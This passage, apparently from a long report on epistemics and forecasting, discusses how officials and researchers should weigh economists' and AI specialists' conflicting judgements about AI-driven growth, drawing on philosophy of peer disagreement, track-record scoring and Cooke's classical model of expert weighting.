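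Some invented numbers show how much the official's own opinion matters. Suppose that good judges answer questions like this one correctly 70% of the time and poor judges 50% of the time, and that the economist is equally likely to be either. The official is 80% sure that explosive growth is coming. By the official's estimate, the probability that a good judge would deny it is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, compared with 0.5 for a poor judge. The economist's denial therefore lowers the official's estimate that the economist is a good judge from 50% to 43%. A colleague who is 80% sure that explosive growth is not coming would raise that estimate to 55%, and a third official with no opinion either way would leave it at 50%.

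All three officials heard the same remark and know the same things about the economist, so their verdicts differ only because they have different opinions about growth. Each official's calculation is valid if their confidence is justified, but the economist's disagreement is one reason to question that confidence.

### Judging people on independent grounds

Philosophers study a closely related problem, which is how far two people who disagree should each move towards the other's view. Adam Elga argued in 2007 that your confidence in your own side should match how likely you would have thought yourself to be right before you considered the question. If two friends are equally good at judging horse races and disagree about which horse won, each should therefore be 50% sure of having seen correctly. If each were 70% sure instead, then after 100 such disagreements each would expect to have been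 right about 70 times, and could be more than 99.99% sure of being the better judge without ever having learned the result of a race. Elga calls this absurd, and an official who marks the economist down after every disagreement is making the same mistake.

The philosopher David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls the underlying rule Independence. Under this rule, when you evaluate someone's belief to decide whether to change your own, you should not rely on the reasoning that led you to your own belief. This rules out dismissing the other person as wrong because you are right.

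The rule allows you to use facts about how each person reasoned. In one of Christensen's examples, two friends with equally good records split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. Both should become much less sure. If one of them had used a calculator and checked the sum several times, that person could stay fairly confident, because the method is reliable whatever answer it gives. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen adds the case of a friend who is known to be bad at sums involving sevens, splitting a bill that has three. There is similar reason to doubt an economist who has never used a language model, or who has a book to sell about the AI bubble. The official can count either fact against the economist without assuming anything about future growth.

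Christensen's rule addresses whether to change your mind about the disputed claim, whereas the ministry wants to know how far to trust the economist on inflation. Answering the ministry's question takes an extra step, but the first step can be circular in the same way.

### Ann and Beth

Independence seems to demand too much. On almost every controversial question, some equally clever and well-informed person disagrees with you, so you would have to give up most of your opinions. Elga answers with an example in which Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of politics, disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion and asks whether Beth is as likely as she is to be right.

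Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong on most of these questions, so she can expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too, without relying on her own view of abortion. A disagreement about arithmetic is different because it isn't connected to a set of other disputes.

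Opinions about AI cluster in a similar way. People who expect explosive growth also tend to think that AI will soon do its own research and that superhuman AI could escape human control. An official who holds all these views could reason as Ann does, and discount the economist's opinion on any one of them because the economist disagrees about the others.

The obvious objection is that Ann's reasoning is still circular, because she judges Beth by her answers to the linked questions and marks those answers using her own opinions. If so, she should treat the whole cluster as one large dispute and set all of it aside. Elga replies that setting aside so much of Ann's outlook would leave no fact about what she thinks of Beth's judgement, so his rule would not tell her to change her mind. Christensen doubts this, because Ann would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the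 arguments, which may be enough to judge her by.

Christensen's objection is stronger in the economist's case than in Ann's. Inflation is mostly outside the AI cluster, and the ministry has years of inflation forecasts that it can score without settling any question about AI. Elga points out that Ann cannot use Beth's skill at mathematics to judge her on ethics, because they also disagree about which skills matter for ethics. The ministry, however, can use forecasting tournaments to estimate how far skill in one subject carries over to another, because the results do not depend on anyone's view of AI.

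Christensen also considers a man in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone is deluded and that Elvis told him so. If you set aside everything he disputes, you have nothing left to show that you are saner than he is. Christensen's solution is to move towards another person's view only as far as you have good independent reason to think they are as well informed as you and as likely to have reasoned correctly. You have almost no such reason for the man in the hat. Professional economists have training and published work, so an AI researcher cannot dismiss them in the same way.

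A long series of disagreements can still justify losing trust in someone. Christensen illustrates this with almanacs. Suppose that 99% of almanacs are right about 98% of facts, while 1%, from a careless publisher, are right about only 1%. You have good reason to think yours is one of the reliable ones. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it on one yes-or-no fact, your confidence in that fact should fall from 98% to about 60%. If the stranger's almanac also contradicts yours on the next fact, your confidence in the first should rise to about 93%, because the stranger probably has one of the bad almanacs.

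AI optimists and sceptics contradict each other on long lists of claims, but neither side can conclude from this that the other is unreliable unless it has separate evidence that its own views are reliable. Similarly, someone with two conflicting almanacs needs a reason to trust one of them, such as knowing who published it. Feeling sure isn't enough, because both sides feel sure. Many disagreements about AI also follow from one underlying disagreement, so twenty of them may be little more evidence of unreliability than one.

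### What an outcome settles

Once 2035 arrives, the three officials can check the economist's forecast against what happened, so their earlier opinions about explosive growth no longer matter. A good judge had a 70% chance of being right, and a poor judge had a 50% chance. If there has been no explosive growth, the economist was right, and all three officials should raise the chance that the economist is a good judge to 58%. If there has been explosive growth, all three should lower it to 38%.

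An official's opinion can still influence which forecasts count. In the 2022 tournament, AI questions favoured people who expected fast technological progress, and green-technology questions favoured people who doubted it. To keep their own views out of the result, officials would have to choose the questions before knowing the answers, and from more than one field.

This doesn't work for views on long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI's danger to humanity. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The first estimate is more than 160 times the second, so each group could easily conclude that the other had terrible judgement.

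Reaching 2100 safely would be only weak evidence for the sceptics. They gave that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the worried group gave it 80%, so it would favour the sceptics by only about 1.25 to 1. If the catastrophe did happen, there might be nobody left to judge the forecasts. The institute therefore asked the two groups to look together for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. These answers can test parts of each group's reasoning, but they can't directly test the 20% and 0.12% estimates of catastrophe. Forecasting records don't help decide between the groups, because short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament was unrelated to views on long-run risk.

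### Advice on shapes from political allies

People may misjudge an objective record even when they are shown it. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people think someone who shares their politics is better at a task unrelated to politics. The researchers recruited 154 Americans online and asked them to sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". They had labelled the shapes at random, so there was no rule to learn. Between shapes, participants said whether they agreed with political statements, for example that a lower voting age would get young people interested in politics.

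After each answer, participants saw the response of one of four advisers. For the shapes, they also learned whether the adviser was right. The advisers were computer programs, but participants believed they were people who had taken part earlier. Two advisers were correct on about 80% of the shapes and two on about 50%, which is no better than guessing. In each pair, one adviser agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and the other on 20%.

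In the second part, participants sorted 120 new shapes and could consult one of two advisers for each. They expected a bonus for doing well. Someone with no preference would have picked each adviser 25% of the time. The researchers then repeated the study with slight changes. The table shows how often participants chose each adviser and how they rated the adviser's competence at sorting shapes, from 0 to 100.

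| Adviser | Chosen, first study | Competence, first study | Chosen, second study | Competence, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same politics, 80% accurate | 33% | 75 | 33% | 72 |
| Same politics, 50% accurate | 30% | 69 | 27% | 67 |
| Opposed politics, 80% accurate | 24% | 63 | 23% | 62 |
| Opposed politics, 50% accurate | 13% | 56 | 18% | 58 |

In both studies, participants thought the politically like-minded guesser was better at sorting shapes than the accurate adviser with opposed politics. They also chose to consult the guesser more often, although in the second study the difference could have been due to chance. In the first study, when the adviser they consulted disagreed with them, they switched to the adviser's answer about equally often for both (57% and 58%).

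The result may overstate the bias in the general population. Only people who could correctly identify which advisers resembled them continued to the second part, 97 in the first study and 101 of 186 in the second. This excluded people who had paid little attention to the advisers' politics, who would presumably have shown less bias. Participants also had to keep track of four advisers at once after seeing only 20 shape answers from each, of which the accurate advisers got 16 right and the guessers 10.

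Even so, the updating rule gives a direct record much more weight than a clue from another domain, and these participants did roughly the opposite. They seem to have misremembered the record in their allies' favour rather than ignored accuracy on purpose, since they had money at stake. An official relying on memory might likewise remember economists who share the official's view of AI as having forecast inflation better than they did.

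Marks and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people rated others' ability to value financial assets. Participants gave others considerable credit for correct judgements they had agreed with, but hardly any for those they had disagreed with. This bias would work against anyone who was right about AI when most people disagreed.

### How unrelated beliefs line up

When everyone trusts people who agree with them, the effects can spread to a whole community. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) studies why people who disagree about one subject so often disagree about others with no logical connection to it. It uses a computer simulation of agents who are honest, want the truth, and share all their evidence.

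The agents are like doctors who treat two unrelated illnesses. Each illness has an old pill that works half the time and a new pill that might be slightly better or slightly worse. Both new pills are in fact better, but the doctors don't know this. For each new pill, each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that it is better.

In each round, every doctor treats a group of patients for each illness, say 20, with whichever pill they currently favour. Only doctors who favour a new pill learn anything, because everyone already knows how well the old ones work. They all then see each other's results. A doctor fully accepts their own results but discounts a colleague's, according to how far apart their beliefs are. The doctor's confidence that a colleague's reported results really happened is

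trust = 1 − *d* × *m* × (1 − *p*)

and it cannot go below 0. Here *d* is the distance between the two doctors' beliefs, counting both illnesses, *m* is the general level of mistrust, and *p* is how likely the doctor thought those results were before hearing of them.

Suppose one doctor's beliefs in the two new pills are 0.9 and 0.9, and a colleague's are 0.8 and 0.2. If only the first illness counted, the distance between them would be 0.1. With a mistrust of 2 and results that the first doctor thought 75% likely, the doctor's trust in the colleague's results would be 0.95. But their disagreement about the second illness raises the distance to about 0.71 and lowers trust to about 0.65. That is below the 75% the doctor started with, so hearing the colleague's results on the first illness makes the doctor less confident that they happened, and the doctor's belief moves in the opposite direction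 from the evidence. Weatherall and O'Connor also ran a version in which doctors ignore such reports instead.

When mistrust is low, the doctors usually all reach the truth about both pills. As mistrust rises, they split into stable camps that disagree about both illnesses. Their beliefs about the two illnesses are more strongly correlated than they would be if they judged trust separately for each. This happens even though the illnesses are unrelated, because each doctor listens to the same colleagues about both. When mistrust is very high, there can be four camps, one for each combination of beliefs.

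The community also ends up with fewer true beliefs. Doctors who wrongly favour the old pill stop testing the new one, and they no longer trust the colleagues who could correct them. The same could happen to people who argue about AI. If AI researchers and economists discount each other on everything, the researchers lose what economists know about how slowly firms adopt new technology, and the economists lose the best information about what the systems can do.

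The rule that produces this is reasonable for each doctor because, as Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge, someone who often reaches conclusions you think are wrong does look unreliable to you. They claim only that factions could form this way, not that real ones always do. Their model also assumes that everyone is honest. In related models where some participants spread falsehoods, mistrust can protect the rest. And if the doctors based their trust on whichever belief they shared most closely, discussing more subjects might bring them together. The doctors also have no scored forecasts, so they cannot learn that a colleague who disagrees with them is usually right.

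### Credit for being right

Giving people credit for having been right doesn't have to be circular. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. He expected to hear about malaria nets, but most of the conversations were about the dangers of AI. He warned in Vox that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting the movement from the world's poorest people. He now says that he was extremely obviously wrong, and he trusts the people who took AI seriously "much, much more".

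His change of mind is a more independent judgement than the official's verdict on the economist, because he is crediting people he disagreed with at the time for an outcome that anyone can see. He also explains his mistake. He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, but such institutions turned out to be worse at predicting than he thought. He had also distrusted any argument that needed several leaps of imagination.

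To support his new trust, Matthews cites the accurate predictions for 2025 by Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, as well as Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness*, which many readers thought wildly aggressive. The report projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026. When Matthews wrote in April 2026, the total was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion.

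But he calls trusting the whole community "a blunt heuristic", and its members disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. They can also underestimate how fast AI will improve. *AI 157 Burn the Boats* reported in February 2026 that a few months earlier Cotra had expected AI to reach 24-hour software tasks only at the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored 14.5 hours on the same measure, which is based on a 50% success rate. The measurement was very noisy, but at the rate of progress then, AI would have passed 24 hours within about three months.

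Matthews also has a personal connection to the community, since he now works for the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long funded AI safety work. His argument may still be right, but it would be more persuasive coming from an outsider.

Readers of Matthews's post on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a different objection. One who had once thought little of AI now accepted that the safety community had been right about its progress, even too cautious, but doubted that the community had made AI any safer. This reader pointed out that *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator* had already made the dangers familiar. Others replied that the community had helped build up safety research and government institutes. Another commenter thought the community's early work might have made the race to build AI start sooner.

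The blogger henryaj develops this last point in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers. They intended it as a safety technique, but it proved essential for making chatbots useful. Other effective altruists worked out how predictably models improve with size, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. The blogger admits that all this might have happened anyway.

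If henryaj is right, some of the community's predictions came true partly because its members worked to make them true. Those forecasts are therefore weaker evidence of foresight, as are forecasts by company leaders, who can see unreleased models. henryaj's point also separates two kinds of judgement that Matthews's trust could cover, since someone can predict a technology correctly and still give poor advice on how to respond to it.

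Another commenter extended the trust much further, to the researchers who think AI systems might be conscious, arguing that this idea sounds as implausible now as transformative AI did in 2015. But most ideas that sounded implausible in 2015 still do, and no forecast that has come true is evidence about whether a machine has experiences.

Matthews is more careful about predictions he doubts, such as robot factories in the desert. He does not expect these soon, but he will listen to anyone who argues for them. He compares this to how historians treated Edward Keenan, who argued that the Bolshevik Revolution was a minor episode in Russian history. They might call him crazy, but nobody would have called him a fool. A good record on AI is enough to earn such a hearing on other subjects, because listening takes little effort. Acting on a forecast of 30% growth would cost a finance ministry a great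 deal, so that requires better evidence.

### The predictors nobody remembers

Matthews's experience has a selection problem. He noticed the AI community because it turned out to be right, and people have mostly forgotten the groups that made equally bold predictions and were wrong. He mentions one himself, the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists whose speculation he says went badly wrong. The well-known futurists Luu reviewed were generally wrong too.

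Suppose 100 groups each stake their reputation on a wild-sounding technology. Ten have real foresight and a 50% chance of being right. The other 90 are guessing and have a 5% chance. On average, five groups with foresight and 4.5 guessers will succeed, so a group that succeeds is about 53% likely to have real foresight, up from 10% beforehand. Success is strong evidence of foresight, but on these invented figures nearly half of the successful groups were lucky.

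Detailed predictions are harder to get right by luck than a general belief that AI will matter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote AI 2027, published an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through it with him and called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". Anyone can check the essay against what happened, so it is better evidence about Kokotajlo than his membership of a community that was broadly right. It may still be a selected example, since few people would have gone back to it if he had not become famous for AI 2027.

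## How should policymakers and researchers weight these experts?

The finance ministry can split a forecast of AI's effect on growth into two questions. It can ask the people with the best record on AI how likely rapid progress is, and ask economists how that progress would affect growth. That way, it doesn't have to choose between its economist and the AI researchers who disagree with the economist.

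### Splitting the forecast

Suppose economists expect growth of 2% a year without rapid AI progress and 3.5% with it. The 3.5% is the median economist's forecast for the late 2040s in the survey by Karger and colleagues, where economists on average gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance. Expected growth is then 0.14 × 3.5% + 0.86 × 2% = 2.21%. If forecasters with good records on AI put the chance at 50%, using their figure raises expected growth to 2.75%, which would make the economy about 11% larger after twenty years. A ministry that does this changes only the part of the forecast that lies outside economics, and it does not have to decide whether its economist is a good judge in general.

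The 50% can be compared with the economists' 3.5% only if both figures refer to the same thing. The survey's rapid scenario requires AI to match people on cost and reliability, and robots to work in any home or factory. Someone who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics has not shown that they can forecast progress in robotics.

Disagreement about AI's effects matters about as much as disagreement about its capabilities. The economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 after rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%. If the chance of rapid progress stays at 14%, raising the growth forecast for that scenario from 3.5% to 7% increases expected growth to 2.70%, nearly as much as raising the chance to 50% did.

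The split works badly if economists' models break down at extreme capabilities. Those models are based on a history in which machines never did most of the work. Karger and colleagues cite theoretical models in which AI automates both production and research, and growth then keeps accelerating. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. If the ministry thinks there is a one-in-five chance that rapid progress would bring growth of 15% instead of 3.5%, average growth in the rapid case is 5.8%. Expected growth is then 2.53% if rapid progress has a 14% chance and 3.90% if it has a 50% chance, so the AI specialists' odds matter two and a half times as much as they would if growth in the rapid case were 3.5%.

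Nobody has a track record of forecasting the one-in-five scenario, because nothing like it has happened. The ministry would do better to treat it as a separate risk, and estimate tax revenue and unemployment in that case, than to average it into a forecast of 2.53%.

Economists and AI specialists also know things relevant to each other's questions. Shortages of power stations and chips could slow AI, and economists know a good deal about shortages. AI specialists know whether a model that writes excellent software is likely to be useful in a hospital. The two groups should therefore write the scenario together and give their estimates separately.

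### Cooke's classical model

Within each half, the ministry still has to decide whose numbers to use. In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for this, now called the classical model. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, food poisoning and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

Each expert answers test questions as well as the questions the ministry cares about. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For every question, the expert gives three numbers that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of true answers will fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

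The calibration score measures how well the answers fit that pattern. If *N* is the number of test questions, *s* the share of answers that fell in a range and *p* the share that should have, the analyst calculates

2 × *N* × the sum over the four ranges of *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*)

An empty range adds nothing to the sum. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. The analyst looks up this probability in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom.

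On ten test questions, if the answers fall 0, 5, 5 and 0 in the four ranges, the sum is 2.1 and the score is about 0.55. This expert was slightly too cautious, since a calibrated expert should expect about one answer in ten to fall in the two outer ranges. If the answers fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, the sum is 15.0 and the score is about 0.002, because six answers fell in the outer ranges. Answers falling 1, 4, 4 and 1 would have scored 0.83.

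An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. The score compares the expert's forecast with one that spreads the probability evenly over this interval. If *p* is the probability the expert gives a range and *r* is the share of the interval it covers, the information score is the sum of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *r*) over the ranges, averaged over the questions.

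An expert's weight is the product of the two scores. The table compares two economists, assuming that the interval runs from 0% to 10% inflation and that their ranges are about equally wide on every question.

| | Cautious economist | Overconfident economist |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% and 95% estimates of an inflation rate | 1%, 3%, 7% | 2%, 3%, 4% |
| Answers in the four ranges | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
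| Calibration score | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.29 | 1.16 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| Share of the weight | 99% | 1% |

The overconfident economist's forecasts are four times as informative but get almost no weight, because calibration scores vary by factors of hundreds and information scores vary much less. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. To set the cutoff, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting group forecast on the test questions as if it came from a single expert, and keeps the value that produces the best score.

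### Does it beat treating everyone equally?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 33 real studies to compare weighting experts by their performance on test questions with weighting them equally. They calculated the performance weights from 80% of each study's test questions and scored the group forecast on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible 80/20 split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, a result that would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good.

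Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 42. On the held-back questions, performance weights had a lower average calibration score (0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights), but they did better overall because their forecasts were narrower and therefore much more informative.

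This evidence partly answers an objection in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), that earlier comparisons graded the model with its own scoring formula and on the same questions that set the weights. Holding questions back solves the second problem but not the first. The best evidence using a different measure is an analysis that Colson and Cooke describe, in which the performance-weighted group's middle estimate was closer to the truth than the equally weighted group's in 74% of 75 million comparisons. Those comparisons are different ways of dividing the questions in 62 studies, so they amount to far fewer than 75 million independent tests.

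Other researchers have found a smaller advantage for performance weights. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem, removed one test question at a time and found that performance weights beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could be chance. Cooke replied that this procedure is unfair, because removing a question on which an expert did badly raises that expert's weight just before the group has to answer it. His criticism is sound, but even in Colson and Cooke's own data, equal weights did better in one study, from San Diego, however they divided the questions.

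The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues found that 8 experts received some weight in at least one division of the questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which questions the analyst held back. A ministry could end up relying on one economist because of two or three test questions.

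The newest objection matters most for economics. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that the calibration score treats the test questions as unrelated. Suppose the ministry tests its economists on inflation in ten countries, and a jump in energy prices pushes all ten answers between an economist's middle estimate and the top of their 90% range. That economist's score is about 0.001, worse than the overconfident economist's, because the formula counts one missed event ten times.

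In one of Calleo's examples, six experts answered 20 questions about oil markets and economic growth. He estimated that the questions carried about as much information as 11 unrelated ones. The usual method gave all the weight to one expert with a calibration score of 0.011. After Calleo corrected for the links between questions, that score rose to 0.107 and a second expert received about a sixth of the weight, though whether the second expert qualified depended on how Calleo modelled those links. The same problem affects the finding by Cooke and colleagues that about three-quarters of 530 experts were calibrated badly enough to fail a standard statistical test. Some of them probably failed because one surprise affected several related questions.

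An official can reduce the problem by choosing varied questions. Two each on inflation, wages, trade and other topics would be much better than ten on inflation in the same year.

### Test questions from the right domain

The test questions must come from the domain the ministry wants advice on. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, the experts were forecasting food prices, so the facilitator tested them on past changes in food prices. A test for advice on inflation should not include a question about when AI would win an olympiad medal, even if the economist would have answered it badly.

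Economists already know the famous figures, so the ministry could ask about statistics due out next month, or obscure ones such as rents in a country that none of the economists follows. For AI capabilities, it could ask how the next models will score on existing tests.

Economists' forecasts about the effects of extremely capable AI are harder to test, because no past case has a known answer. The closest available test is to ask about early effects, such as how many firms will be paying for AI in a year's time or how fast output per hour will grow in software companies. Good answers would show that an economist understands how firms adopt AI now, but they would be weak evidence that the economist can forecast an economy in which machines do most of the work. For that part of the forecast, the ministry should weight the economists about equally.

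### Medians and debates

Few ministries will do the work the Classical Model requires. Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Someone has to write good questions, interview the experts and understand the statistics well enough to explain the result to a minister.

The easiest alternative is to use the median (middle) forecast of a group. In the 2022 tournament, the median did much better than a typical participant, and no single reckless adviser can move it far. But it won't correct an error that most of the group shares, such as the general failure to foresee AI's progress in mathematics.

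If the advisers give ranges, the ministry should average their probabilities rather than the ends of their ranges, as Cooke and colleagues recommend. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a number lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends gives a 90% range of 5 to 6, which both experts are at least 90% sure is wrong. Averaging the probabilities gives a forecast that covers both possibilities.

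Combining experts' probabilities improves single-number forecasts too. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their median estimates was 533, but the median of their combined probabilities was close to the true figure of 200. Across 49 studies, averaging the experts' medians produced errors about 1.5 times as large as combining their probabilities with equal weights did. Weighting the experts by performance reduced the errors a little further.

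If time is short, choosing the group carefully may matter more than how the ministry combines the forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite research suggesting that a crowd's accuracy may depend more on its members' skill than on the method of combining their answers.

A structured debate between opposed groups takes longer than calculating a median forecast, but it gives the ministry reasons as well as a number. The Forecasting Research Institute held one between people who disagreed about AI's danger to humanity. The ministry could do the same with economists who expect 3.5% growth after rapid AI progress and AI specialists who expect 10% or more. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree much more about AI's effects than about its pace, so the debate should start from an agreed scenario for the technology.

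Like the institute's two groups, the two sides should then look for questions that will be settled soon and on which they would give very different odds. Suppose the economists give a 5% chance that output per hour will grow by more than 4% in 2028, and the specialists give a 40% chance. If it does, the result favours the specialists by 8 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the economists by 0.95 to 0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. The ministry would learn more from a few questions like that than from further argument, even if nobody changes their mind during the meeting.

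### Experts without a record

Most experts have never had their forecasts scored. Economists who answer regular surveys of professional forecasters are a partial exception, and Clements reviews research comparing their accuracy. But some of the best-known surveys identify respondents only by number, so an official would have to ask an economist for their forecasting record.

Even institutions that sell forecasts rarely keep a track record. *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (Mouynes, 2026) graded 135 year-ahead outlooks from fifteen institutions, including Goldman Sachs and the International Monetary Fund, and a second researcher scored each one independently. Only 16% named the event that later moved markets, and only three outlooks explained how it would affect an investor's portfolio. Mouynes's main complaint is that the outlooks gave "no odds, no deadlines,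 no way to lose."

The 16% is a harsh measure, because naming the year's biggest surprise in advance is very difficult and the graders knew what the surprise was. Mouynes also runs an advisory firm that competes with some of the institutions. The lack of odds and dates is the more useful finding, because a forecast like "AI is a risk" can never be wrong without them, and anyone can check for them by reading an outlook.

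The ministry can start a record by asking an expert for three things. The first is odds, because "unlikely" could mean 2% or 30%. The second is a date and a measure, so that "AI won't do much to prices" becomes something like "an 80% chance that inflation will be between 1.5% and 3% at the end of 2028". The third is what would change the expert's mind. An answer such as "two quarters of falling wages in the most exposed jobs" gives the ministry something to watch for. An expert who can't think of anything is probably not relying on evidence.

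Five short-term questions a quarter would produce 20 results in about a year. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a forecasting record became more informative than intelligence tests after roughly that many results. Until then, the ministry could score people by how close their forecasts are to the group's average, a method that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe for questions whose answers are a long way off. This method would have failed on AI in 2022, because nearly everyone doubted that AI would soon win olympiad gold and the few who expected it would have received low scores.

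The ministry can also judge whether an expert's confidence matches their reasons. *Misplaced trust in expertise* compares two astronomers who believed in canals on Mars. Giovanni Schiaparelli reported straight lines on the planet in 1877. They were an illusion, but his claim was reasonable given the telescopes of the time. Percival Lowell used the same observations to argue that intelligent aliens had dug the canals for irrigation. Both were wrong, but only Lowell was an unreliable source, because his claim went far beyond the evidence. An official could have seen this at the time by reading both men's arguments.

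### People who work for AI companies

AI company staff know how unreleased models perform, so a ministry that ignored them would lose the best information about the next year or two. But they also gain from high expectations, so believing everything they say would let them set the ministry's forecast.

Insiders' bias has a known direction, so the ministry can correct for it. Suppose that insiders who know a breakthrough is near say so 95% of the time, and that insiders who know it isn't near say it is 60% of the time. Hearing "it's near" then favours a breakthrough by only about 1.6 to 1, while hearing "it's not near" counts against one by 8 to 1, because few insiders would say it unless it were true. These percentages are invented, but any one-sided interest has this effect. Dates allow a simpler correction based on past predictions. Todd found that when company leaders said "six months",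 they usually meant six to eighteen months, so the ministry could read "two years" as two to six years.

Insiders' forecasts of AI's effects need a different correction, because they are about economics. The AI specialists in Karger and colleagues' survey, who included policy researchers as well as company staff, expected rapid AI progress to bring more growth than economists did. They also expected worse results for workers by 2050, with unemployment at 8% rather than 6%, and 40% of output going to workers rather than 45%. People trying to promote AI would probably have left out the harm to workers. The forecasts may still be wrong, since someone can know how a model works without knowing how wages will respond to it.

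Critics of AI can have interests too, such as a book to sell about the AI bubble, and the ministry should similarly correct for these in the opposite direction.

### Advice for an official choosing advisers

An official should recruit separately for the AI and economics halves of the question, and put in writing which half each adviser is there for. An economist with a good record on inflation and a bad one on AI belongs on the economics side. The official should give that economist the AI specialists' probabilities and ask for a forecast that assumes they are right. If the economist keeps returning to whether AI can really do these things, the official should expect little help from them on other unwelcome scenarios, which also require reasoning from assumptions they dislike.

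Advisers and officials should all answer the same forecasting questions. A ministry that scores its advisers but not its own staff can't tell whether the advisers add anything. It should also keep the forecasts of people it stops consulting, or after a few years its records will include only the advisers who did well.

An official who has to decide by Friday can ask five economists and five people who forecast AI well, then spend an hour on arithmetic. This means taking the median answer from each group, calculating expected growth, and repeating the calculation with the most and least optimistic answers. If the policy looks sensible at all three growth figures, the disagreement about AI doesn't matter for that decision. If not, the official knows which estimate to spend the next month studying.

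### Advice for a researcher citing an economist

A researcher is in an easier position, because an economics paper comes with its data and argument. If an economist has measured how a minimum wage affected employment, the researcher can check the method and see whether other studies agree. The economist's opinion of language models has no bearing on either check, and a footnote about it would mislead readers.

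This changes when the economics depends on an assumption about AI. Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by 0.66% over ten years assumes that firms will find it worthwhile to automate tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy. A researcher who cites the 0.66% should give the 4.6% in the same sentence. Readers who think today's models can profitably do twice as much can then double the estimate to about 1.3% without rejecting the rest of Acemoglu's reasoning.

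Researchers should take more care when quoting an economist's opinion than when citing a paper, because readers can't inspect how the economist reached that opinion. For a claim about inflation, researchers should check whether other economists who study inflation agree. For a claim about what AI can do, they should cite a test result or someone who works on AI, even if the economist is more famous and more quotable.
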